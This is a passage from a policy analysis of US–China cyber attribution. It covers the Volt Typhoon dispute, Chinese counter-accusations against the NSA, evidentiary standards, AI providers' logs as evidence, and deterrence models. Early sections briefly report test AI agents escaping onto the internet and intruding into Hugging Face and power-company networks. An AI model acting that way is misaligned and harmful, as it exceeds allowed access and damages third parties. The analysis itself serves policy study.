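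The AI channel has one advantage over the military line. It grew out of trade talks between officials who meet often and have business to finish, so they would probably answer a call. But they would also have to persuade their own security agencies to wait for an explanation.

### LaRoche's criticism

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche also draws on the Cold War contacts. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the United States and China still have not agreed on when an incident warrants a notice or how to respond to one. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack even with the channel in place.

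Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first. Named contacts, a system for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help them clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun is mostly listing what the channel still needs rather than rebutting LaRoche. Harjani, too, thinks the mechanism is easy to achieve but questions whether the governments would use it effectively.

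Another reply is that a channel can be worth having before the criteria are ready. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, eight years before they agreed on a specific duty to report accidents. But LaRoche's point is stronger for AI than it would have been for nuclear weapons. Superpower leaders didn't need a list to know that a stray bomber was worth a message. An official who hears that some test agents reached the internet has no similar instinct for whether to report it. In May and June, the OpenAI staff who saw the early signs did not realize how serious they were.

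The two governments could start on shared criteria without revealing secrets. Officials from each side could go through the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published and mark which ones they would have reported, on what day and with what information. Differences between the two lists would show which parts of the definition needed work. Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could get in the way.

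### A warning as cover for a real attack

A government could also abuse the channel. It could send an agent into a rival's power grid on purpose and, if the rival noticed, report it as a test that had gone wrong. The rival would then risk either accepting a lie or punishing an honest mistake.

An attacker who passed off a deliberate attack as a runaway test would have to tell the victim which country the agent came from. Tracing an attack that far can take weeks, and a covert attacker normally wants to avoid being traced. The excuse is therefore most useful to an attacker who already expects exposure. A notice that arrives before the victim has complained deserves more trust than one that arrives afterwards. But timing alone can't show whether an attack was deliberate. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and the evidence still suggests an accident.

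The recipient could also ask for information that an attacker would not want to give up. If the sender must list every account its agents created and every machine they entered, the recipient can close the accounts and secure the machines. An attacker who broke in to keep access for later use would then lose that access. The attacker could leave an account off the list, but if the recipient found it, nobody would believe the intrusion was an accident.

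This works less well against spying. The sender can promise to delete the substation settings its agents copied, but the victim can't check whether it has. A false notice could therefore protect an intelligence agency that already has the files and no longer needs the access. The best defense is probably to count the notices each side sends. After the events of 2026, one report of a lost agent in a power company is believable, but a third report from the power grid within a year would not be.

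## Why each government rejects the other's evidence

The United States and China regularly accuse each other of hacking, and each usually dismisses the other's accusations as unproven. The best-documented dispute is over Volt Typhoon, the group that US agencies say gained hidden access to American infrastructure for the Chinese state.

### How Volt Typhoon became a public accusation

On May 24, 2023, Microsoft named and described a Chinese state group that was breaking into infrastructure on the US mainland and in Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. US agencies published a joint warning with four allies the same day. Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

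By February 2024, American officials were more confident. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI said with "high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself to reach the machines that run physical equipment.

The agencies' evidence came from investigating break-ins at the victims. The intruders had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They repeatedly stole passwords from the same organizations, in one case probably from three servers over four years, and otherwise did little except look around. They tried default passwords on industrial equipment, and in one case entered a control system from which they could have reached another. The agencies concluded that neither the targets nor the behavior fitted ordinary espionage.

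This is good evidence of the group's purpose, although a spy might also keep a way in and wait. It is much weaker evidence of who employed the intruders. They left little code of their own to recognize because they mostly used tools already on the victims' machines, and they hid their traffic behind hijacked home and office routers. The agencies presumably had other grounds for blaming Beijing that they kept secret.

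### Why accusers publish so little

If the NSA had a message in which a Chinese officer ordered one of the break-ins, publishing it would convince many people. But the officer's colleagues would learn which phone or server was leaking and stop using it. If the NSA had got the message by hacking a Chinese ministry, it would also be admitting to an intrusion of its own.

Beijing can find out what its own agencies did without the NSA's help, so an accuser publishes evidence mainly for other audiences. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu et al., 2022), a joint project of American and Chinese think tanks, describes Washington's reasons for making its accusations public, which include deterring hackers, warning possible victims and rallying allies. Washington can do much of this without persuading China.

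The accuser also chooses when to announce its findings. On January 31, 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had deleted the group's malware from hundreds of American routers. The heads of the NSA, the FBI and CISA testified to Congress about Chinese hacking the same day, five days before the president's budget request was due. Chinese analysts took the timing as a sign that the agencies had invented the threat to get more money, but an agency that wants money also has good reason to hold back a true finding until announcing it would help.

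A government risks little by denying an accusation, because no court or agreed body will rule on the facts. In August 2026, US authorities seized web domains belonging to two hacking platforms, which they said a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY had created. Jones's *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the campaign had used hijacked internet-connected devices for years. The News International's *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (2026) lists NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve among the institutions involved.

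The next day, Lin Jian of China's Foreign Ministry said the American statement lacked evidence and brought up an alleged American attack on China's timekeeping center (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). American officials also backed away from claims that government agencies had been hacked, saying the agencies were targets, not victims (iTnews, *US officials backpedal on claims that gov agencies were hacked*). Retreats like this make later denials easier to believe.

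Private researchers can sometimes publish more than a government. In October 2026, a team at Lumen, an American telecoms company, described a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon kept replacing in quick succession. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group had used it to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation. If these accounts are right, years of public accusation did not make the group stop.

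### China's counter-reports of 2024

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published three reports on Volt Typhoon in 2024, together with a state laboratory and the Chinese security company 360. The first, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon* (2024), complained that Microsoft and the five governments had blamed China without explaining how they knew. The criticism was reasonable, but CVERC's alternative explanation was weak.

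CVERC's analysts took 29 file fingerprints from the Western warnings and found 13 of the files in VirusTotal, a public database of suspicious software. The database linked these files to five internet addresses. All five also appeared in a report by the security company ThreatMon on Dark Power, a ransomware gang. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely a criminal group.

CVERC itself reported that the same addresses were connected to many other attacks, so they may just be servers that all kinds of software contact. Dark Power also left its victims ransom notes, while Volt Typhoon tried to stay unnoticed for years. CVERC cited research by the security company Trellix as evidence that the two were connected, but Trellix said its research did not substantiate this, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*.

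CVERC also found the list of addresses in ThreatMon's report hidden behind a picture on the back cover. CVERC's researchers alleged in Global Times' *US company revises evidence after truth about 'Volt Typhoon' revealed by China* (2024) that Washington had told companies to alter their reports. The hidden list is odd, but the overlap in addresses would still be weak evidence that the two groups were the same.

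The second report, in July, proposed a new motive. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024), it alleged that US agencies had invented Volt Typhoon to save Section 702, a law that lets them collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and was due to expire at the end of 2023.

In October 2024, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* presented source code from Marble, an American toolkit for disguising malware. Marble can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. CVERC also used leaked NSA documents to argue that the United States pre-positions itself in other countries' networks, for example by intercepting network equipment before delivery and installing backdoors.

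The documents are relevant to what the United States does, but they don't show that it faked this case. Volt Typhoon rarely used malware once inside a network, so there was little code to plant Chinese words in. SentinelOne's *China’s Influence Ops* suggests that CVERC wanted to stir up the American debate over Section 702, help push foreign technology out of Chinese government systems and distract Europeans from Chinese spying. SentinelOne is an American security company, and its account of CVERC's motives is about as hard to check as CVERC's account of Washington's.

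### The Geneva meeting of December 2024

Chinese officials reportedly took a different line in private. In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* described a half-day meeting they had held with the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva the previous December. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's Foreign Ministry, indicated at the meeting that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan. The remark startled the Americans, who were used to hearing Chinese officials blame criminals, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the story, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

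The evidence for an admission is thin. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Its article, quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, calls the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission, but Wang might have meant a general warning that support for Taiwan has consequences. Even if the Americans were right, he did not legally adopt the hacks as China's own, which would require a clear and explicit statement at the highest level of government.

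Still, if most of the delegation understood him correctly, the Chinese officials already knew what had happened and wanted to talk about Taiwan, so better proof would not have changed China's public answer. They could do so because the meeting was secret and the wording was vague enough to deny later.

### China's accusations against the NSA

China has made similar accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list, accusing them of hacking the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. They said the NSA had also attacked energy, transport, water and telecommunications networks in the surrounding province. They also implicated the University of California and Virginia Tech, according to RTHK's *China accuses NSA of cyberattacks on Harbin Games* (2025).

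When China accused the NSA of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, it gave outsiders little to check. One published detail was the claim that the NSA had sent "unknown encrypted data packets" to certain Windows computers (Fortune, 2025). Windows computers routinely receive encrypted traffic, so the claim means little without the addresses or the data. The Record's *China accuses NSA of launching cyberattacks on Asian Winter Games* noted that China went further than usual by naming individuals, since it typically publishes no technical specifications with its accusations.

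In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry claimed "irrefutable evidence" and said the NSA had attacked employees' phones from March 25, 2022, and used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers from April 18, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency* (2025). It also counted 42 kinds of "special cyberattack weapons" (Fortune, 2025). The ministry warned that such an attack could disrupt power supplies, finance and space launches, according to Cui's *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (2025).

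China's computer emergency team also published a technical analysis of the tools, which makes this case stronger than the one over the Games. But recognizing an NSA tool would not prove that the NSA was using it, because hackers leaked many of the agency's tools in 2016 and 2017. Like the American agencies, the ministry had to infer what the intruders planned to do from the access they had gained. If the NSA did break in, it may have wanted to interfere with the clocks or only to read the staff's messages.

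| | Volt Typhoon | Asian Winter Games | Time Service Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuser | US agencies and four allies | Harbin police | Ministry of State Security |
| Detail on the intrusion | File fingerprints, methods, examples from victims' networks | Targets and a mention of encrypted packets | Dates, ways in, analysis of tools |
| Public evidence against the government | Little | Three names and two universities, with little to support them | Mainly the tools |
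| Support from outside the accusing government | Several security companies, including Romania's Bitdefender | None known | None known |
| Response | Denial and three counter-reports | No immediate comment from the US embassy | None, according to China |

The Americans published much better evidence that an intrusion took place. On who ordered it, both governments mostly ask the world to trust them.

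### How much proof an accuser owes

The United States holds that international law does not require an accuser to disclose its evidence. Egan of the State Department said in 2016 that a state need only act reasonably in the circumstances. China has argued since 2015 that a state must substantiate its accusations, as the UN experts' report of that year recommends.

Each government's position serves its own interests. The United States makes more accusations and relies heavily on secret intelligence, so a duty to disclose evidence would burden it more. But the American rule also lets China accuse the NSA without showing much evidence, and China's accusation over the Games would probably fail a strict version of China's own test.

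Neither government has specified how much proof is enough. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), written by Chinese and European lawyers, sets out the possible standards. The lowest is prima facie evidence, which suffices unless the other side rebuts it. Next come evidence that outweighs the opposing evidence, "clear and convincing" evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The usual view is that the standard should rise with the severity of the response, so an accuser would need more evidence to justify a retaliatory cyberattack than a diplomatic protest.

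Both teams agree that an accused state does not have to prove its innocence just because an attack came from its territory. They also found no government whose published legal position says that states are legally required to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation.

The Chinese team and the Europeans disagree most sharply about evidence that an accuser obtained illegally. The Chinese team would in principle reject it, and considers retaliation based on it unlawful. The Europeans would let a state rely on it if the accusation is correct, but would still hold the state responsible for how it got the evidence. Under the Chinese rule, the United States might be unable to use some of its best evidence, because American spies may have hacked Chinese networks to collect it.

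The American law professor Eichensehr (2020) criticizes the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for blocking standards of evidence. She proposes that accusers publish enough evidence for others to check the claim against their own data. The file fingerprints in the Volt Typhoon case partly meet this standard, as CVERC showed by running them through a public database, but the mention of encrypted packets in the Harbin case does not.

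Fan Yang, a legal scholar at Xiamen University, makes a similar proposal in his chapter of the study by Levite and colleagues, with "clear and convincing" evidence as the default. He points out that international law sets no clear penalty for a false accusation. More practically, he suggests requiring an accuser to first consult the accused in private, within a time limit.

Private consultation would let a government stop an operation without admitting to it in public. It would also warn the hackers to remove their traces, so the accuser would need to save its evidence first. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar arrangement for dangerous maneuvers at sea. Under a 1972 agreement, their navies complained to each other through attachés and reviewed incidents every year. Chen, Master and Lee report in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*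 that China says it had already raised its concerns about the Harbin case with Washington, so private consultation would not be entirely new to the two governments.

### An independent body to judge attacks

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues for the American think tank RAND, proposed an international consortium to investigate major cyberattacks, with no states as members. Technical, policy and legal experts would run the investigations, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. They would work at a victim's request and publish their findings. The consortium would need members from rival countries to keep political influence out of its findings, according to a summary by the Internet Governance Project.

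Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a similar body the same year, but he wanted experts from governments as well as from companies, universities and civil society. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

Victims, security companies and network operators would have to supply most of the data in either case. For attacks on American targets, that means mostly American companies, which China already distrusts. CVERC accused Microsoft of promoting the Volt Typhoon allegations to win government contracts. A consortium could add data from 360 or another Chinese company, but 360 helped write the counter-reports, so Washington would distrust it too.

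Choosing the experts would be just as hard. A researcher at a Chinese state university would take a serious personal risk by signing a finding against the Ministry of State Security. An American with Pentagon funding might hesitate to blame the NSA. A unanimity rule would let one side's experts block a finding, while the losing side could call a majority decision political.

The comparison with the IAEA also has limits, because IAEA inspectors can visit nuclear sites with governments' consent and can measure uranium. A body without states as members would have no right to enter a ministry in Beijing or the NSA's headquarters. In the Volt Typhoon case, such a body could usefully have compared the companies' data and tested the supposed link to Dark Power, but it probably would not have learned who gave the orders.

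No impartial international consortium judges cyber disputes between the US and China today. Both governments hack other countries, so an impartial investigator might expose their own operations. A government that accused the other would also lose control over the timing of its accusation, and might have to share secret evidence with foreigners to get the finding it wanted. Smaller countries would gain the most from a consortium because they can't investigate a state attack on their own, but they have the least data to contribute.

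### AI companies' records as evidence

The logs of a hosted AI model avoid some of these problems. The provider routinely keeps them, so using them as evidence need not expose a spy or depend on an illegal break-in. This could meet the Chinese lawyers' objection to stolen evidence, but a Chinese official would still ask whether an American company had made up the logs.

The victim's records are the best check on the provider's. In the Ohio case, the provider could show the commands its model produced, and the engineers could show the commands that ran on their network. If hundreds of them matched to the second, anyone faking the evidence would have had to forge both sets. A third party, such as the dental-software firm in Lyon whose access key the attacker stole, could confirm part of the story. The provider could also give a neutral institution a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs.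 If anyone changed the logs later, they would no longer match the fingerprint, but this would not rule out false entries made on the same day.

A provider would probably use AI to search millions of sessions for an attacker. Chen and colleagues write that such tools don't change the standard of proof, but that how they reach a result may be hard to explain or verify. Investigators should therefore be able to hand over the matching log entries, so Chinese analysts could repeat the search with their own tools.

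Even genuine logs may not show who the customer worked for, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Reports that Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA make the company's neutrality harder to defend. The neutrality of Chinese providers is no easier to defend, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support the country's intelligence work.

Company records are most believable when they hurt the company that publishes them. OpenAI had little to gain by falsely admitting that its agents broke into Hugging Face. But an American provider that catches Chinese hackers pleases its own government and advertises its security team. It would also have trouble publishing a case in which the hackers worked for the NSA, because the operation would be classified. The American logs that reach the public could therefore all be genuine and still show almost only foreign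 hackers.

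## How doubt about blame weakens a promise

The US and China can each punish the other for hacking without convincing it of anything. But a promise between them holds only if each expects the other to punish it if it cheats and leave it alone if it doesn't. Doubt about who attacked weakens both expectations, and a small model shows by how much.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose Beijing has promised to stay out of American power grids. The same reasoning applies if Washington made the promise. Beijing gains g if it breaks the promise, for example through access that it could use in a war. Beijing loses L if Washington punishes it, perhaps through sanctions or by sending American agencies back into Chinese power grids. Washington can misjudge, so it punishes Beijing with probability p if Beijing broke the promise and q if Beijing kept it.

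If Beijing breaks the promise, it can expect g − p × L. If it keeps the promise, it can expect −q × L, because Washington may still blame it for somebody else's attack. Keeping the promise is at least as good when −q × L ≥ g − p × L, which rearranges to:

(p − q) × L ≥ g

So only the gap between p and q deters. A government that expects the same punishment either way might as well hack.

Suppose L = 10 and g = 4. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, breaking the promise adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the expected penalty, which is more than the gain, so the promise holds. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, it adds only 3, so the promise fails. If q had stayed at 0.1, the added penalty would have been 4, just enough for the promise to hold.

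Washington could try to rescue the promise with a harsher penalty. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, L would have to be at least 13.3, a third higher than before. But a harsher response usually calls for stronger evidence, which Washington lacks here. Washington could also punish on weaker evidence, but that raises q along with p. If p rose to 0.8 and q to 0.6, the gap between them would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2.

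Beijing's own estimates of p and q are what matter. As Lin points out, an attacker can't be sure of staying hidden either, and deterrence is possible only because of that risk. Washington therefore doesn't need certainty, as long as Beijing thinks it is much more likely to be punished for cheating than for keeping its word.

### More attackers, same investigators

The gap between p and q depends partly on how much hacking others do. Suppose American investigators look into 100 intrusions in a year, of which 20 come from the Chinese state and 80 from criminals, other states and stray AI agents. They blame China for 70% of its intrusions and 10% of everyone else's. That makes 14 correct accusations and 8 wrong ones, so 64% are correct.

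Now suppose cheap AI agents raise the number of intrusions by others to 480, while the investigators stay as good as before. There are still 14 correct accusations but now 48 wrong ones, so only 14 of 62, or 23%, are right.

When three out of four accusations are wrong, a careful government would wait for stronger evidence before punishing anyone. That would lower p, even though its investigators had got no worse. A less careful government would punish anyway, which would raise q.

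The US could also miss that China had kept its word. If China stopped all 20 of its intrusions while everyone else's rose from 80 to 480, accusations against China would rise from 22 to 48. The US would probably conclude that China had cheated, and China would conclude that it gains nothing from restraint.

Catching more of China's intrusions would hardly make accusations more reliable. If investigators traced all 20 correctly, only 20 of 68 accusations would be right, or 29%. To get back to 64%, they would have to cut the share of other people's intrusions that they blame on China from 10% to about 1.7%. Better ways to rule China out would therefore help a promise between governments more than catching China more often. Keeping AI models away from criminals would also help, because it reduces the number of other suspects.

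These figures depend on the ratio of China's intrusions to everyone else's. If China also used AI agents to attack six times as often, the share of correct accusations would return to 64%. AI therefore makes accusations less reliable only if it increases other people's hacking faster than China's. That seems likely, because state agencies could already do much of what amateurs need AI agents to do. But a ministry with AI agents could also attack many more targets than before.

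AI may also change how accurately investigators trace attacks, but *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says it is unclear whether tracing will get easier or harder overall.

### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

The small model treats p and q as fixed. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a larger model, with several possible attackers and one defender, in which p and q depend on what everybody does. At most one attacker gets an opportunity at a time, and it knows its own gain from attacking. The defender then sees an imperfect signal, such as the choice of target, the location of the servers or the style of the code. It works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty and retaliates against a suspect if it is sure enough. It gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one.

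An attacker in this model holds back if its gain is smaller than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of facing retaliation. This is the condition (p − q) × L ≥ g with L set to 1.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each:

- It can miss an attack. While Stuxnet was wrecking their centrifuges, the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage from within.
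- It can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the US Defense Department attributed an intrusion to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attack seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
- It can see an attack where there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database to the FBI. Hackers working for the party's Michigan branch were running a test.

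The most important result is that one attacker's aggression can make it easier for others to avoid blame. If criminal gangs become more aggressive, the defender has more reason to suspect a gang, rather than China, whenever it finds an intrusion. It therefore retaliates less against China, which gives China more reason to attack. China's additional attacks in turn take some suspicion off the gangs. In equilibrium, every attacker attacks at least as often as before, although China's own aims have not changed.

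Attackers already exploit doubt about blame. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate those that attack often and are easy to identify. China's reputation makes it an attractive disguise, and they think fear of such disguises helps explain why the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate against China.

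If AI makes third parties more aggressive, Beijing is more tempted to cheat on a US–China promise. But if Beijing does stop its intrusions, the remaining attackers lose some of their cover and have less reason to attack. Washington would then gain more from the promise than an end to China's own intrusions.

### When better detection backfires

It seems obvious that better tracing should strengthen a promise. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, it depends on what gets better.

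| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Finds more attacks and always identifies the attacker correctly | Never more |
| Finds more attacks, with identification as good as before | Never more |
| Raises fewer false alarms | Never more |
| Misses an attack that it would otherwise have detected but pinned on the wrong suspect | Never more |
| Finds more attacks whose authors are hard to identify | Can be more |
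| Gets more certainty about evidence that was already enough for retaliation | Can be more |

One of their examples shows how finding more attacks can backfire. Israel and Saudi Arabia may each attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and recognizes the rest as Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes a third for Israeli ones, and recognizes the rest as Saudi. Israel attacks in four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be 76% sure that it is, so it retaliates.

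Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but those look Saudi. The deterrent falls apart step by step:

1. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia has nothing more to fear and attacks at every opportunity.
3. Some of those extra Saudi attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt drops to 62%, and it stops retaliating against Israel too.
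4. Israel then attacks at every opportunity as well.

Iran detects more attacks than before but deters none of them. An AI monitoring tool could have a similar effect if it found thousands of previously unnoticed intrusions but gave few clues about who was behind them.

The second example, about chasing certainty, has a single suspect, North Korea. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that an attack took place. Three-quarters of North Korean attacks produce a warning that points to North Korean servers, but the same warning also appears a quarter of the time when nobody attacks. In equilibrium, North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack.

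American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea attacked. When a warning comes without the code, they trust it less than before, because they might have found the code if the attack were real. If North Korea attacked as often as before, a warning without the code would be right only 40% of the time, which is too low to justify retaliation. North Korea can therefore attack more often, and its attack rate rises from a quarter to a third.

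AI companies' logs could play the same role as that piece of code. If Washington came to expect a provider's records in every strong case against China, an intrusion that used an open-weight model, which leaves no such records, would seem less likely to be China's work than it does today. Beijing could also argue that the missing records point away from China.

The backfiring results are only possibilities, and most improvements in the table help. The results also assume that attackers know, at least roughly, how good the defender's evidence has become, and that the defender decides only after each attack whether to retaliate. If the defender can commit itself in advance, attackers attack less, or at least no more often. The best commitment may call for less retaliation after a very ambiguous attack, not harder retaliation every time. In their policy essay *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to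 Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three researchers imagine the theft of plans for a fighter jet, apparently by China, with some signs pointing elsewhere. They advise aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't.

### When the victim knows and stays silent

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is vulnerable if the victim can hurt it by blaming it, and the victim may or may not know whether this is so. Staying silent harms the victim, for example through public anger at a government that does nothing. Blaming an attacker that it can't hurt also harms the victim, by making it look weak.

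Suppose a victim is unsure whether its attacker is vulnerable. It gains 4 points if it blames a vulnerable attacker, loses 6 if it blames an invulnerable one, and loses 1 if it stays silent. Blaming is the better choice if the victim is more than 50% sure that the attacker is vulnerable. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 4, the victim only needs to be more than 20% sure.

In the small model, which leaves out wrongful punishment, a vulnerable attacker might gain 4 from an attack and lose 10 from blame. It then holds back from attacking an unsure victim only if it sees more than a 40% chance that the victim knows enough. An attacker that is not vulnerable should always attack, whatever the victim learns about it. Peace is therefore stable only if both sides are vulnerable. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own tracing and does better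 to reduce the attacker's gain from an attack or increase its loss from blame.

They suspect that many Chinese attacks on American companies failed this test. The United States considers commercial espionage illegitimate, so it may not want to retaliate by stealing Chinese companies' secrets. Charging individual Chinese officers may have been the best response available, even if it did little to the officers or their government.

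Tracing still matters in the blame game when the attacker is vulnerable. A government that can't tell who is attacking it, and doubts that its rival is vulnerable, may strike first because it expects to be a victim anyway. Edwards and colleagues therefore think the situation would be more stable if both sides could trace attacks well. A third party or an accident can also set off a conflict if the victim wrongly blames its rival and the rival then has reason to hit back. An American test agent that accidentally entered a Chinese power company's network would be such an accident.

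### Washington's reluctance to punish

Washington has been naming Chinese hacking groups for years, so it may seem to know enough already and lack only the will to act. Egloff and Smeets (2021) observe in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to the usual view, somebody has attributed much of the significant activity.

Salt Typhoon is the best recent evidence for this objection. In this years-long campaign, Chinese-linked hackers got into telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere, and reportedly into the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance. In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign to avoid derailing the trade truce, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain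 Trade Truce* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) added that the administration had not publicly responded to any of several Chinese attacks on government agencies over the previous year. If the *Financial Times* report is right, officials held back because of trade, and better evidence would have made no difference.

Washington also put off measures meant to prevent future spying. Ahead of a planned 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, it shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on sales of Chinese equipment for data centers, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*.

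When Washington does act, the penalty can be small. The FBI dated the QTFY group's hacking campaign back to 2018, according to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026), but the public response in August 2026 was to seize web domains, which a hacking group can replace. Small penalties may even do harm. Baliga and colleagues found that giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because the defender will sometimes use it instead of a harsher one.

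The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the scales* (2015) that the attacks that matter most are also the easiest to trace, which is another reason to worry less about tracing. An ambitious operation against a well-defended target takes many steps, and the attacker can make a mistake at each one. The victim of a serious attack will also spend far more on finding the culprit and be readier to punish it. Anonymous attacks should therefore be common against low-value targets and rare against high-value ones, as they seem to be. On this view, punishment deters attacks on the most valuable targets, and everyone else should invest in defense.

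### The objection in terms of p, q, L and g

The objection is largely right about the present. To see why, split p into two parts: the chance t that investigators trace an attack to the right government, and the chance w that Washington then punishes it. Likewise, q is the chance f of a wrongful accusation multiplied by w. The promise then holds when:

w × (t − f) × L ≥ g

Suppose tracing is excellent, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, but Washington punishes only 30% of the governments it blames. With L = 10, cheating adds 2.55 to Beijing's expected penalty, which is less than the 4 it gains by cheating. Even perfect tracing would raise the added penalty only to 3. Washington would do better to spend money on making its penalties credible than on improving its tracing.

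The promise also fails when the will to punish is strong but the evidence is weak. If Washington punished 90% of the governments it blamed, but t were 0.5 and f were 0.2, cheating would add 2.7. A promise that relies on punishment needs both, because a low value for one greatly reduces the effect of a high value for the other.

Officials are more willing to punish an attack when the facts are hard to dispute. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and designs for a NASA Mars orbiter from American military networks, in a breach known as Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of American retaliation to uncertainty about who was responsible, not to a lack of will.

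Sanctions from October 2026 support the same conclusion. Less than a month after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer. A federal jury had convicted him in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about AI, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Better relations between the two governments had not prevented the sanctions. Beijing strongly objected to them, as ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported. This is weak evidence about hacking, though, because Ding was an insider whom the FBI could arrest, a law required the sanctions, and they did little more than bar Americans from investing in the five entities.

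The record of naming Chinese groups is also better evidence about t than about f, because outsiders can count how often Washington blames China but can't easily count how often it does so wrongly. An f that was harmless when few groups could run a sophisticated campaign becomes a serious problem when thousands of people can. Attribution that was good enough in 2021 may therefore be too unreliable for a promise about AI-run attacks.

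Lindsay's argument is easier to defend than the general claim that attribution is good enough. An attack that blacked out Ohio would still take many steps, and Washington would spend whatever it took to find out who did it. Both p and L would be high. AI removes some of the old clues, but AI agents also make mistakes and can leave thousands of log entries.

An intrusion like the hypothetical one at the Ohio electricity company is a harder case. It is small and quiet, so p is low. It does no damage, so Washington would find it hard to justify a large L. Yet the access might be worth a great deal in a war over Taiwan, so g is high. Lindsay's reasoning therefore gives more support to a promise not to cause blackouts than to one not to prepare for them.

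The two governments can also lower g, which requires no tracing. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists four ways to prevent harm: threats of punishment, defenses that deny the attacker success, entanglement (an attack on a trading partner also hurts the attacker) and norms. Only punishment depends heavily on attribution. If American power companies removed intruders sooner, the access would be worth less to Beijing. In the example with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, cutting g from 4 to 3 would be just enough to make the promise hold, without better tracing or a harsher penalty.

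## What the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking achieved

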